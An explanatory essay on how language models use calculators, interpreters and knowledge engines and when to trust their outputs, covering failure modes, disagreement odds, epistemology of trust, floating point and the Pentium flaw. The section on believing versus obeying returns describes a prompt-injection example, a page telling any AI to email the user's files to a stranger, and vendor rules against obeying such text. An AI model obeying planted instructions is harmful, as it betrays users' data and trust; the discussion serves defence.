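# When a language model should trust its tools: calculators, code interpreters and curated knowledge bases

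## How language models use calculators, code interpreters and knowledge engines

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token as a likely continuation of the text before it. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those picks. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. In tool use, the model hands part of a task to other software, such as a calculator, an interpreter that runs Python code, a database of facts or a search engine. Whether to rely on the software's output depends on what can go wrong in this exchange, so this section first explains how the exchange works.

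An invented country has 12 million people and 48,000 square kilometres of land. What is its population density, and how long will its population take to double if it grows by 1.5% a year? The density is 12,000,000 / 48,000 = 250 people per square kilometre. After t years, a population P becomes P × 1.015^t. Setting that equal to 2P gives t = ln 2 / ln 1.015, or about 46.6 years, whatever the starting population.

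### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user puts this question to a chat assistant that has a Python interpreter. The application sends the model the question and a description of each available tool, which includes its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema (a formal list of its inputs). OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. They take up space there and cost money like any other text.

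The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the input would be a short program:

```python
import math
print(12_000_000 / 48_000)
print(math.log(2) / math.log(1.015))
```

So far nothing has run. *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary software finds the request in the model's output and carries it out. For most tools that software belongs to the developer, but Anthropic can run it on its own servers for a few, including web search and code execution. The text that the tool sends back is called the return, in this case 250.0 and 46.5555 with some further digits. The application adds the return to the conversation and calls the model again with the question, the tool descriptions, the call and the return as input. The model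 then writes either an answer or another call, in which case the process repeats.

A tool's result reaches the model as text, alongside the user's words and the model's own. Anthropic notes that the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and the result. If a broken interpreter returns 64.5555 instead of 46.5555, the wrong answer therefore arrives in the same form as the correct one would.

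A loud error is a failure that the tool reports. For example, in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, servers flag a failed call with a field named isError so that the model can correct its inputs and try again. A silent error is a wrong result in the expected format, with no sign that anything failed. The server can flag only what it can detect, so it won't flag a program that runs normally but divides by the wrong number.

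### Why models need tools

Language models are usually given tools because they calculate unreliably and because their weights omit many facts and retain others that are out of date. Karpas, Abend and colleagues gave both reasons in *MRKL Systems* (2022), when GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. They predicted that bigger models would improve at arithmetic but still not reach "the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s".

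Language models still make arithmetic errors when they work without tools. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing out any working, most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. Multiplication is hard for a system that writes digits in sequence because carries make distant digits depend on one another, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. Writing out the working helps a lot. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 single-operation problems, from addition to logarithms, and asked for answers to three decimal places. Without tools, the models averaged 85.3%, and the best reached 94.0%. Most were small or mid-sized, so the strongest models may well do better, but the best score in the test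 still falls short of a pocket calculator's accuracy.

Small error rates also compound. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculate that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get a chain of fifty additions right less than 1% of the time. At 99% accuracy per addition, it would still get the whole chain right only about 60% of the time.

Facts are the harder problem because better training cannot teach a model about events that happened after training ended, or about information that was never in the training text, such as a company's customer list. Yang and colleagues report that the same 14 models averaged 54.7% without tools on 418 factual questions, many with answers that change over time. The question about the invented country avoids this difficulty because it supplies both figures. For a real country, a person or a tool has to look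 them up.

### What each kind of tool can get wrong

Executors, such as calculators, Python interpreters and computer algebra systems (programs that manipulate formulas as well as numbers), compute whatever the call contains. They typically fail by giving a correct answer to the wrong problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that an interpreter will faithfully execute a wrong program. Executors also have limits that are easy to overlook. The calculator in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) handled only the four basic operations and rounded every result to two decimal places. It would return 1 + 0.015 as 1.01 or 1.02, depending on the rounding rule. With those values, the doubling formula gives the country a doubling time of about 70 or 35 years, respectively.

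A curated knowledge engine is a store of facts that people, or a process they manage, select, structure and maintain, and that software can query. Examples include Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, and Wolfram|Alpha, a commercial service that answers factual and mathematical questions. Wolfram|Alpha also computes, so it is partly an executor. A stored fact may be wrong or out of date, or it may be true but about something else. *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT queried Wolfram|Alpha for the size of Mercury, got data on the wrong Mercury, and sent another query to correct the error. Even data on the right subject can depend on definitions. A country's area may or may not include its lakes, and a population figure applies to a particular year.

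Open web search returns passages from pages that nobody vetted for the purpose. It has all the weaknesses of a knowledge engine, and in addition the pages may be wrong or deliberately misleading, and the search engine may rank a poor page above a good one. Some search tools also use a language model to summarise the results, which can reintroduce a model's errors. Being called a tool is little evidence that something is reliable, since the question-answering tool in *Toolformer* was itself a language model.

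### Five steps at which an answer can fail

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, hold that a tool's output is accurate when the input is correct, the surrounding context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works. This describes the tool's output well, but the user receives the model's answer, which depends on five steps: choosing the tool, formulating the call, executing it or looking the fact up, reading the output, and reporting it.

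A model can choose badly by skipping a tool it needs or by calling an unsuitable one. Skipping the tool does little harm in the example of the invented country, because the rule of thumb that divides 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a doubling time of 46.7 years, which is close enough for most purposes. A web search would do more harm, since the country does not exist and any figures the search returned would describe a different place.

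Mistakes are hardest to notice in formulation, the step in which a model turns the question into a program or a query. For example, a model asked how long a quantity growing at 1.5% a year takes to double might have the interpreter divide 100 by 1.5. The interpreter correctly returns 66.7 with no error message, but the answer is about 20 years too high because the program ignores compounding.

Execution can fail visibly, as when an interpreter crashes, or silently, as when a calculator rounds too early. The corresponding failure in a knowledge engine is an outdated or incorrect entry. Deterministic tools give the same output whenever the input and the whole environment are the same, and Sun and colleagues judge that most errors with these tools come from the input. They add that faults in the tool itself mostly produce no error signal.

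The model then has to read the result, including its unit. Suppose a tool returns a population density of 647.5 people per square mile, which equals 250 per square kilometre. If the model overlooks the unit and reports 647.5 people per square kilometre, its answer is wrong by a factor of about 2.6, even though every tool worked correctly.

The last step is reporting the tool's result to the user. A model may receive 46.5555 and still write "about 45 years", or add a remark that nothing in the result supports. It also has to decide what to leave out. In Wolfram's example about ocean depth, the tool returned much more than ChatGPT passed on to the user. A model can also accurately report a wrong result, as the models tested by Yang and colleagues often did.

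### From routers to the Foundation Tool

The early systems of 2022 and 2023 moved arithmetic out of the language model. Karpas and colleagues, at the Israeli company AI21 Labs, built a router that sent each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. They trained a model to pull the operation and the numbers out of a sentence, using only one-digit examples, and then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. Accuracy was 100% for addition at every length and never below 98% for multiplication. Since the calculator did the sums, every error came from passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. Such errors were common when the wording changed. A model trained on numerals scored 15.6% when the test spelled the numbers out as words.

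In November 2022 two groups had models write whole programs. One of them, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had OpenAI's Codex model turn school word problems into Python and left the calculation to the interpreter. To test the benefit, they replaced one number in each question of a standard problem set with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to a little over 20% when it reasoned and calculated in prose, but only from 72% to about 61% when it wrote programs. They also compared the prose reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large numbers. In 16 it was nearly identical, so in most of these cases the model had kept the same plan and failed at the arithmetic.

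Chen and colleagues found much the same advantage for programs, then examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and text by hand. In 47% the program had the wrong values in its variables, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. They thought the remaining 5% were right after all. The study used Codex, which is long obsolete, and today's models write far better programs, but an interpreter still cannot repair a program that misstates the problem.

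Those systems used a tool because their designers had arranged for it. *Toolformer*, from Meta in February 2023, trained a model to choose when to use one. The model, which was small for its time, first inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, and software ran them all. A filter then kept only the calls that made the next few words easier to predict. If L⁺ is the prediction error with both the call and its return, and L⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call and with the call but no return, the filter kept a call when L⁻ − L⁺ reached a set threshold. After training on the filtered text, the model would stop mid-sentence to make a call, then continue writing once software had inserted the return. It beat the much larger GPT-3 at filling in missing facts.

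The method needs only a handful of human examples for each tool. But the filter tests whether a tool's output helps predict the text that follows, which doesn't guarantee that the output is true. A model trained this way also sees mostly outputs that fit the surrounding text, so it has little chance to learn to reject one.

Wolfram|Alpha became available in ChatGPT as a plugin on 23 March 2023. The model could send it a query in plain English or a program in Wolfram Language, and could rewrite a program that produced errors. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes both, advised users to check what ChatGPT had sent and what the plugin had returned. OpenAI later replaced plugins with customised versions of ChatGPT, and Wolfram's tool became one of them.

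On 23 February 2026 the company launched a successor, the Foundation Tool, meant for any model. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram calls the approach computation-augmented generation. It gives a model results computed on the spot, whereas the better-known retrieval-augmented generation gives it passages from existing documents. Developers can reach the tool through the Model Context Protocol, an agent with a built-in language model, or separate components. Wolfram recalls that in 2023 it was unclear whether models would need tools, and he considers the matter much clearer now. His description of the tool's knowledge as precise is a vendor's claim, but the figures on unaided multiplication support his case for giving models tools.

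Connecting language models to tools has become routine. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for these connections, counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The standard lets a tool declare the format of its output and recommends that the receiving software check each output against that format. The check covers only the format, so a correctly formatted population figure that is ten years out of date will pass.

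## What it means for a model to trust a tool

A model relies on a tool's output when its answer depends on that output being right. We can test this by changing the output and seeing whether the answer changes. If the interpreter in the population example returns 260.0 instead of 250.0 and the model's answer becomes 260 people per square kilometre, the model is relying on the interpreter. If the answer is still 250, the model isn't relying on it, even if the answer mentions using Python.

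A model trusts a tool to the extent that it tends to rely on the tool's outputs without checking each one. Trust between people involves more than reliance. Annette Baier observed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people we trust can betray us, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Her example was Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A model's trust in a tool is reliance of this kind and implies nothing about the model's feelings.

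A model's trust in a tool is calibrated when its reliance on each result rises and falls with how likely that result is to be right. Accepting a random 90% of the results from a tool that is right 90% of the time does not achieve this. Out of 100 results, the model would on average keep nine of the ten wrong ones and reject nine of the 90 right ones. It would do better to accept everything, unless its own answers were more accurate than the tool's. To calibrate its trust, the model needs some sign that separates right results from wrong ones, such as an old date on a population figure or a number of implausible size. *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of how people use machines, makes a related distinction. An operator's trust can match a machine's overall ability without changing between the situations the machine handles well and those it handles badly.

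### Believing a return and obeying it

A model can believe a web page's statements without obeying its instructions, or the reverse. For example, a page might contain a country's population and, further down, an instruction for any AI system that reads it to email the user's files to a stranger. The companies that make Claude and ChatGPT have published rules relevant to both belief and obedience.

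Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents and search results as conversational inputs. These inputs do not come from Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions it acts on, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude should use judgement in deciding how far to believe them. It might reasonably trust a "well-established programming tool" unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites. The rule on obedience is firmer, since Claude should treat any instructions inside these inputs as information and not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on what its principals want. The same rules apply when one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, because their outputs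 are conversational inputs too.

The constitution's passage on tools is short and leaves room for more detailed guidelines on particular tools and on how to weigh search results of differing reliability.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then system messages, developers and users. Tool messages come last, under the label "No Authority". Tool outputs, quoted text and file attachments count as untrusted data by default. The word "untrusted" could mislead, because the rule is about authority. A calculator's output is untrusted in this sense too, but the rule doesn't require a model to doubt that 12,000,000 / 48,000 is 250.

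Users can give a tool's output some authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this implicit delegation among the clarifications of October 2025. The model has to judge how far the delegation extends. OpenAI considers an instruction file in the project's own directory more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not trustworthy at all. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask.

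OpenAI changed the Spec again on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for judgement in situations that instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", although manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. The new version also has more on belief, including a section on context that covers tool results, memories and files, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press. Under this section, models should not use this material just because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date or that they misread it.

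One of the Spec's examples, which KIberblick describes, shows why a rule about obedience is not enough. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The new details are a statement rather than an instruction, and if they are false and the agent believes them, the money goes to the wrong account. Treating commands as information therefore protects a model only if it is also careful about which information it believes.

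In practice, it is also hard for a model to believe what a tool returns without obeying instructions inside it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything a model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. OpenAI concedes that malicious text can be extremely hard to tell from a developer's instructions when nothing separates the two. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The danger is small when an interpreter returns a single number, but greater when a program prints the contents of a downloaded file.

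### The case for trusting by default

Anthropic gives no argument for its presumption in favour of well-established programming tools, but a simple one supports it. The tool is more reliable than the model at the task, its errors are independent of the model's, and checking its output takes extra work. The model should therefore defer to the tool unless there is evidence of a fault.

Whether a tool is more reliable than a model depends on the task. A working interpreter makes almost none of the arithmetic mistakes that models make without tools. But *Toolformer*'s calculator, which gives only two decimal places, did worse on compound growth than the rule of 70, which a model can apply unaided. Similarly, a knowledge engine should beat a model's memory on last year's population of Paris, but it can hardly do better at naming the country Paris is in, and the query may return results for Paris,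 Texas.

A code interpreter is only partly independent of the language model that uses it. It avoids the model's errors in carrying digits, but it runs a program that the model wrote. If the model leaves out compounding, it may calculate a doubling time of 66.7 years on its own and then write a program that repeats the mistake and returns the same number.

Checking a tool's result is worthwhile when the chance that the result is wrong, times the chance that the check would catch the error, times the loss from the error, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose one result in a thousand is wrong and a check catches half of the errors. The check is then worth five cents if a mistake would cost $100, and $500 if it would cost $1 million. A model can roughly estimate the expected size of a result in a few words, so this check is worth making in nearly every case. A second opinion from a human expert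 is worth getting only when a lot is at stake.

A model should still trust executors by default for simple calls with little at stake, unless it has evidence of a fault. That exception is the weak point of this rule. When an error is silent, the evidence has to come from the content of the result, and often the only evidence is that the result conflicts with the answer the model would have given by itself. The model then has to decide how much that conflict should count.

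### When the model and the tool disagree

Let m be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and r the probability that the return is right. Assume that the errors are independent and that the question has one correct answer. If the two answers differ, at most one of them is right. The return is right and the model wrong with probability r(1 − m), and the model is right and the return wrong with probability m(1 − r). The odds in favour of the return are therefore

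r(1 − m) / m(1 − r)

If the model is right 90% of the time and the return 99.9%, the odds when they disagree are 0.0999 / 0.0009, or 111 to 1 in favor of the return. If the return is right only 70% of the time, the odds are 0.27 / 0.07, or about 3.9 to 1, in favor of the model. The table also includes the case where both answers are wrong, assuming that two wrong answers almost never match by chance.

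| Chance the return is right | Odds after a disagreement | Return right | Model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 111 to 1 for the return | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 2.1 to 1 for the return | 65.5% | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| 90% | even | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 3.9 to 1 for the model | 18.9% | 73.0% | 8.1% |

(The model's own answer is right 90% of the time in every row.)

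Siding with the more reliable source is an unsurprising rule, but it is more useful to know how quickly the odds change. When a tool and a model disagree, a drop in the tool's reliability from 99.9% to 95% can reduce the chance that the tool is right from near-certainty to about two in three.

The reliability of the return, r, depends on both the tool and the call the model wrote. If the model expresses the question correctly with probability f, and the tool handles a correct call correctly with probability t, then r is roughly f × t. For a Python interpreter, t is practically 1, so r is roughly f. The same interpreter therefore belongs in the top row when the model writes the right program 99.9% of the time and in the bottom row when it does so 70% of the time.

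The independence assumption is also questionable, because the model produces both its own answer and the call. Suppose it misreads 5% of questions, and each misreading leads both routes to the same wrong answer. On the rest, its own answer is right 94.7% of the time and the return 99.9%. Overall, its own answer is then right 90% of the time and the return about 95%, as in the second row of the table. But a disagreement now favours the return by about 55 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, because it rules out a shared misreading, which would have made the answers match. Matching answers, which would almost certainly be right if the errors were independent, are now wrong about one time in twenty.

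The value of m also needs care, because an average over many questions may fit none of them. For five-digit multiplications without written working, m is close to zero, so the model should not weigh its own answer against the calculator's. A model may also be surer of a rough answer than of an exact one. It cannot produce 46.5555 without calculating, but it might be 99.5% sure that a sum of money or a population growing at 1.5% a year will double in 45 to 48 years. If a calculator whose results are normally right 99% of the time then gives 64.5555, the odds are 2 to 1 that the result is wrong, so the model can be right to reject it even though it could not calculate the exact answer itself.

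### Whether a reliable tool is enough

All of this assumes that r is known. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a source's reliability is enough to justify trusting it, or whether the person using it must also have some reason to think it is reliable.

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is going, at the moment when it happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true, but Russell denied that he knows the time. A program can also be right by accident. Suppose a model needs to double a number but writes code that squares it, then tests the code on 2. The code correctly returns 4, but it would be wrong for every other number except 0. One correct answer is little evidence that a tool works unless a broken tool would probably have given a different answer.

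In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer describes a man whose beliefs are reliable but who has no reason to think so. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who knows nothing about it. The device measures the temperature accurately and gives him correct thoughts about it. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he accepts the thought without asking where it came from. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because he has no idea that his thoughts about it are reliable. The case counts against reliabilism, the view set out in Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

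Reliabilists can reply that an ordinary adult who began to have exact thoughts about the temperature ought to wonder why, so Truetemp may be ignoring grounds for suspicion. The intuition that he lacks knowledge is also unstable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2008) that students were less willing to credit Truetemp with knowledge after reading about someone who clearly had knowledge, and more willing after reading about someone who clearly lacked it.

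The dispute looks less deep for tools than for knowledge in general. Suppose a second patient has an implant that always reads 20 degrees too high. Both men have the same kind of thoughts with the same conviction. The first is far more likely to be right, and if that is all that matters, reliability is enough. But if each man walks past a thermometer that contradicts him, he needs a value for r to decide what to believe, and neither man has one. Calibrated trust therefore takes evidence about reliability as well as reliability itself. A user who accepts every answer from an excellent tool, but would have accepted a bad tool's answers just as readily, has been lucky in the choice of tool.

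A language model is closer to Truetemp's situation when it answers from its weights than when it uses a tool. An answer from the weights comes with no record of its source, while a tool's output at least comes from a tool with a name and a description. But that description is the developer's claim about what the tool does. OpenAI recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge the tool's trustworthiness, so the model still relies on someone else's evidence.

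### Experts, computer proofs and simulations

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such borrowed evidence is respectable, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". If a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe something, then the layperson has good reason to believe it too, even if they can't follow the expert's evidence. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, nobody knows the result of that paper.

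One objection is that laypeople may be unable to tell experts from impostors. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) addresses this, and one of its answers, checking an expert's track record, carries over well to tools. Someone who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether a predicted one happens. Similarly, a user who cannot do long division quickly can check a calculator's answer that 12 million divided by 48,000 is 250 by multiplying 250 by 48,000.

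Trusting a tool raises another difficulty because a tool, unlike a human expert, has no character. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust rests partly on the expert's character, including honesty and a sound sense of the limits of their own knowledge. With an interpreter, the people who have evidence are those who built and tested it, and the user reaches it through a language model that chose the tool, wrote the call and reported the result. If the interpreter and each of the model's three steps work 99% of the time, the whole process works about 96% of the time, and good evidence about Python covers only the interpreter.

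Tyler Burge held that a person can be entitled to accept what a source presents as true without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable, as long as the message is intelligible and there is no stronger reason for doubt. His reason was that intelligible messages normally come from a rational source or from something that a rational source made. *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) applies this view to mathematics that nobody can check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem therefore rested partly on an experiment, and that mathematicians knew it in the way physicists know things. On Burge's view, a mathematician can accept the computer's result and keep the kind of warrant that mathematics gives,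 because reading the printout only gives access to the result and is not part of the grounds for it.

This entitlement is the closest thing in philosophy to trust by default, and it explains why people can use a calculator without studying chip design. It fits language models badly because they produce intelligible, confident text whether or not it is true, which makes intelligibility much weaker evidence of a reliable source than it was in 1998. The entitlement also doesn't help when the model's answer and the tool's output disagree, since both are intelligible and presented as true. Choosing between them requires considering how often each is right.

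*Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, bases trust in computer simulations on their reliability. No human can follow every relevant step of a large simulation, so requiring scientists to do so would rule out its results altogether. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of grounds for thinking that it is: verification and validation (tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results fit the world), robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. This answers much of Lehrer's complaint, because the scientists who use the simulation can give reasons for trusting it.

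A mature Python interpreter does very well on this list, but a program that a model has just written does not, because it has no history and usually nobody has validated it. Robustness analysis is still possible, for example by changing an input and checking whether the output moves sensibly, but it can mislead. The faulty program that divides 100 by the growth rate passes this test, because doubling the rate from 1.5% to 3% cuts its answer from 66.7 years to 33.3, and the correct answer also falls by about half. Expert knowledge catches the mistake, since anyone who knows the rule of 70 expects about 47 years at 1.5%. Putting the answer back into the problem also catches it, since a population growing at 1.5% for 66.7 years increases by a factor of 2.7 instead of doubling.

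Computational reliabilism also faces an old objection to reliabilism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any single belief results from a process that belongs to many types, and the types differ in reliability. The return 46.5555 is the output of a Python interpreter, of a program by this particular model, and of a program by this model for a question about compound growth. The interpreter might be right practically always, the model's programs 95% of the time, and its programs about growth 98% of the time. Philosophers have not agreed on a principle for choosing which of these figures is r. A developer can instead use the narrowest type with enough test results to give a stable figure. Here that means testing the model and the interpreter together on growth questions and counting how many returns are right.

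## Determinism: what it guarantees and what it does not

A deterministic tool repeats its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so determinism alone is not a reason to believe what it returns. People often cite determinism to explain why they trust a calculator or a Python interpreter. Language models, by contrast, usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

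### What the word means

A deterministic tool gives the same output whenever it is run on the same input in the same environment. The environment is everything else that can affect the output. For a Python program, it includes the version of Python, the libraries, any files the program reads, the clock and the processor. Determinism does not guarantee that the output is correct.

Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness. A program that prints 7 in reply to every question is deterministic and almost always wrong. A program that estimates π by scattering millions of random points over a square gives a slightly different answer on each run, yet all of its answers may be right to two decimal places.

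Precision is how finely an output expresses a quantity. The doubling time of 66.6667 years for the invented country has four decimal places, but the right answer is about 47 years.

A deterministic program is reproducible on another machine only if its output stays the same when the environment e changes. A program that prints the name of its operating system is deterministic on any one computer but gives different outputs on a Mac and a Windows machine.

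A proof is an argument that the output is correct for every input of some kind, including untried inputs. No number of repeated runs can establish that. A proof may still contain mistakes unless a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, has checked it.

### From determinism to trust

A deterministic tool gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, but that alone is not a reason to trust the answer. A language model also becomes deterministic if a developer fixes the random draws that select its tokens and keeps everything else the same. Fixing the draws teaches the model no new facts, so it gives the same wrong answers every time.

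If someone has already confirmed a tool's answer to the same input in the same environment, determinism guarantees that the tool will give that correct answer again. But people rarely call a tool to answer a question they have already settled. For a new input, they need some reason to expect the tool to do as well as it did on earlier ones, such as tests on many varied inputs, years of use by other people, or a proof. Determinism keeps this evidence valid as long as the environment stays the same, because the tool will still pass every test it has passed before.

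A tool can be deterministic without being simple, mature or well tested. Those qualities are good reasons to trust a calculator, and they may be what someone means by calling it deterministic.

Determinism also changes what an error rate means. A deterministic tool that is right 80% of the time is always right on 80% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Running it again on the same input returns the same answer whether or not that answer is right, so if the odds that it is right were 4 to 1 before the second run, they are still 4 to 1 afterward. By contrast, if a language model has an 80% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, and its errors are independent, at least two of three attempts will be right 89.6% of the time. In practice the gain from repeated attempts is smaller, because a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again.

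### Surprising results that follow the rules

Some results that look like faults are exactly what the tool's specification requires. Here are two calculations in Python:

```python
print(0.1 + 0.2)           # 0.30000000000000004
print((1e16 + 1) - 1e16)   # 0.0
```

Python normally stores numbers with a fractional part in binary floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of binary digits and a scale. In binary, one tenth is an infinitely repeating fraction, just as one third is in decimal. Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains that on most machines the format keeps 53 binary digits, so the number stored for 0.1 begins 0.1000000000000000055. Python normally hides this by printing a short decimal that converts back to the same stored number. When it adds the stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 and rounds the total, the result is the next number it can store above its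 version of 0.3, so it prints 0.30000000000000004.

In the other calculation, 1e16 means 10^16. With 53 binary digits, the format can hold every whole number up to 2^53, which is about 9 × 10^15. Between 2^53 and 2^54, it can hold only even numbers. 10^16 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 10^16, so the 1 is lost before the subtraction. The addition is off by only one part in 10^16, but the final answer is 0 instead of 1.

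The Python documentation calls this behaviour "not a bug in Python" and notes that other languages using the hardware's floating-point arithmetic do the same. It puts the usual rounding error at no more than one part in 2^53 per operation. That is accurate enough for most purposes, and the error has no visible effect on a population density or a doubling time, but it matters when large numbers nearly cancel. The documentation gives a list of six numbers whose true total is about 0.0000000000008. Adding them one at a time gives −0.005, which has the wrong sign and is billions of times too large.

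A model gets no warning when it computes such a total, but it can write remedies into its program, and these are also deterministic. Python's whole numbers are exact, so (10**16 + 1) - 10**16 gives 1. The standard library also has a module for exact fractions, a decimal module suitable for accounts, and a summing function, math.fsum, that adds the list of six correctly.

### The Pentium division flaw

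Intel's first Pentium processors, released in 1993, got some floating-point divisions wrong. To divide quickly, the chip worked out the quotient two binary digits at a time, using a lookup table with 2,048 entries to choose each step. Later steps could correct a choice that was slightly off, but five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large to correct.

A division that reached one of these entries gave a wrong result with no error message. The best-known case is 4195835/3145727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, and the Pentium returned 1.33374. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) gives the relative error as 2^−14, or about one part in 16,000. Ken Shirriff, who traced the flaw in the chip's circuits for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), stresses that it is deterministic, so a pair of numbers that triggers it gives the wrong answer every time.

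Rerunning the division could not reveal the error, because the chip would look up the same entry and get the same 0. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the flaw public in 1994, got the wrong value for 1/824633702441 on three different Pentiums, and only an older computer gave the right one. A rough estimate would also have missed the error in the best-known case, since the correct answer, 1.33382, and the Pentium's answer, 1.33374, are both close to 4/3. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor would have caught it, because the Pentium's quotient times 3,145,727 is 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the dividend.

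About one in nine billion random divisions triggered the flaw, and Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. But IBM, which made a competing processor, thought that customers might encounter it every few days. Pratt showed that the error rate depended heavily on the numbers being divided. When he started from the number 1 and applied random arithmetic operations to the results, about one division in four million went wrong. When he took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999/14.999999 should be 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329.

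The Pentium is a hardware example of the generality problem, because its reliability depended on which kind of division is counted. It was right 99.99999999% of the time when dividing random numbers, but right to within a millionth about 99.75% of the time when dividing numbers just below small integers. A model's program may well produce such numbers, since rounding often leaves a result just below a whole number.

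The flaw also shows how testing can fail. Pratt observes that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable will not design a test to reach it. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Intel blamed a faulty script for the omissions, but Shirriff argues that their pattern fits a mathematical mistake in the table's design. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

### What makes a Python run vary

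A Python program can also give different outputs on two runs that look identical. The definition of determinism allows this, because something in the environment has changed. The usual causes are these:

| Cause | What changes between runs | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unseeded randomness | A simulation draws different random numbers | Set a seed, the number from which the generator computes its sequence |
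| Hash ordering | Python goes through a set of strings in a different order | Sort the set first, or fix the hash seed |
| Library versions | An update alters a method or a default setting | Record and install exact versions |
| The clock | A program that uses today's date gets a new one | Supply the date as an input |
| Network calls | A website or database changes its data, or fails to respond | Save the response and read the saved copy |
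| Order of parallel sums | Processors finish their shares in a different order | Combine the shares in a fixed order |

Hash ordering is the least obvious source of variation between runs. A hash is a number that Python computes from an object to find the object again quickly. For strings, Python mixes in a random value, mainly to stop attackers from predicting the result. *Clarify that hash randomization is on by default* (Pitrou, 2012), a change to Python's manual, states that these hashes stay constant within one Python process but are not predictable from one run to the next. If a program looks for the longest name in a set of cities and two names tie, it will print whichever Python reaches first, which may be a different city on the next run. *PYTHONHASHSEED and Testing* (2018) describes a software test that passed with one hash seed and failed with another. The manual for mod_wsgi,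 which runs Python programs on web servers, suggests fixing the seed to reproduce such failures.

Version changes can affect even simple sums. In Python 3.12 and later, the built-in sum function adds ten copies of 0.1 and returns exactly 1.0, because it keeps extra digits during the addition. Earlier versions return 0.9999999999999999. A program that tests whether the total equals 1 would therefore take a different branch after an upgrade.

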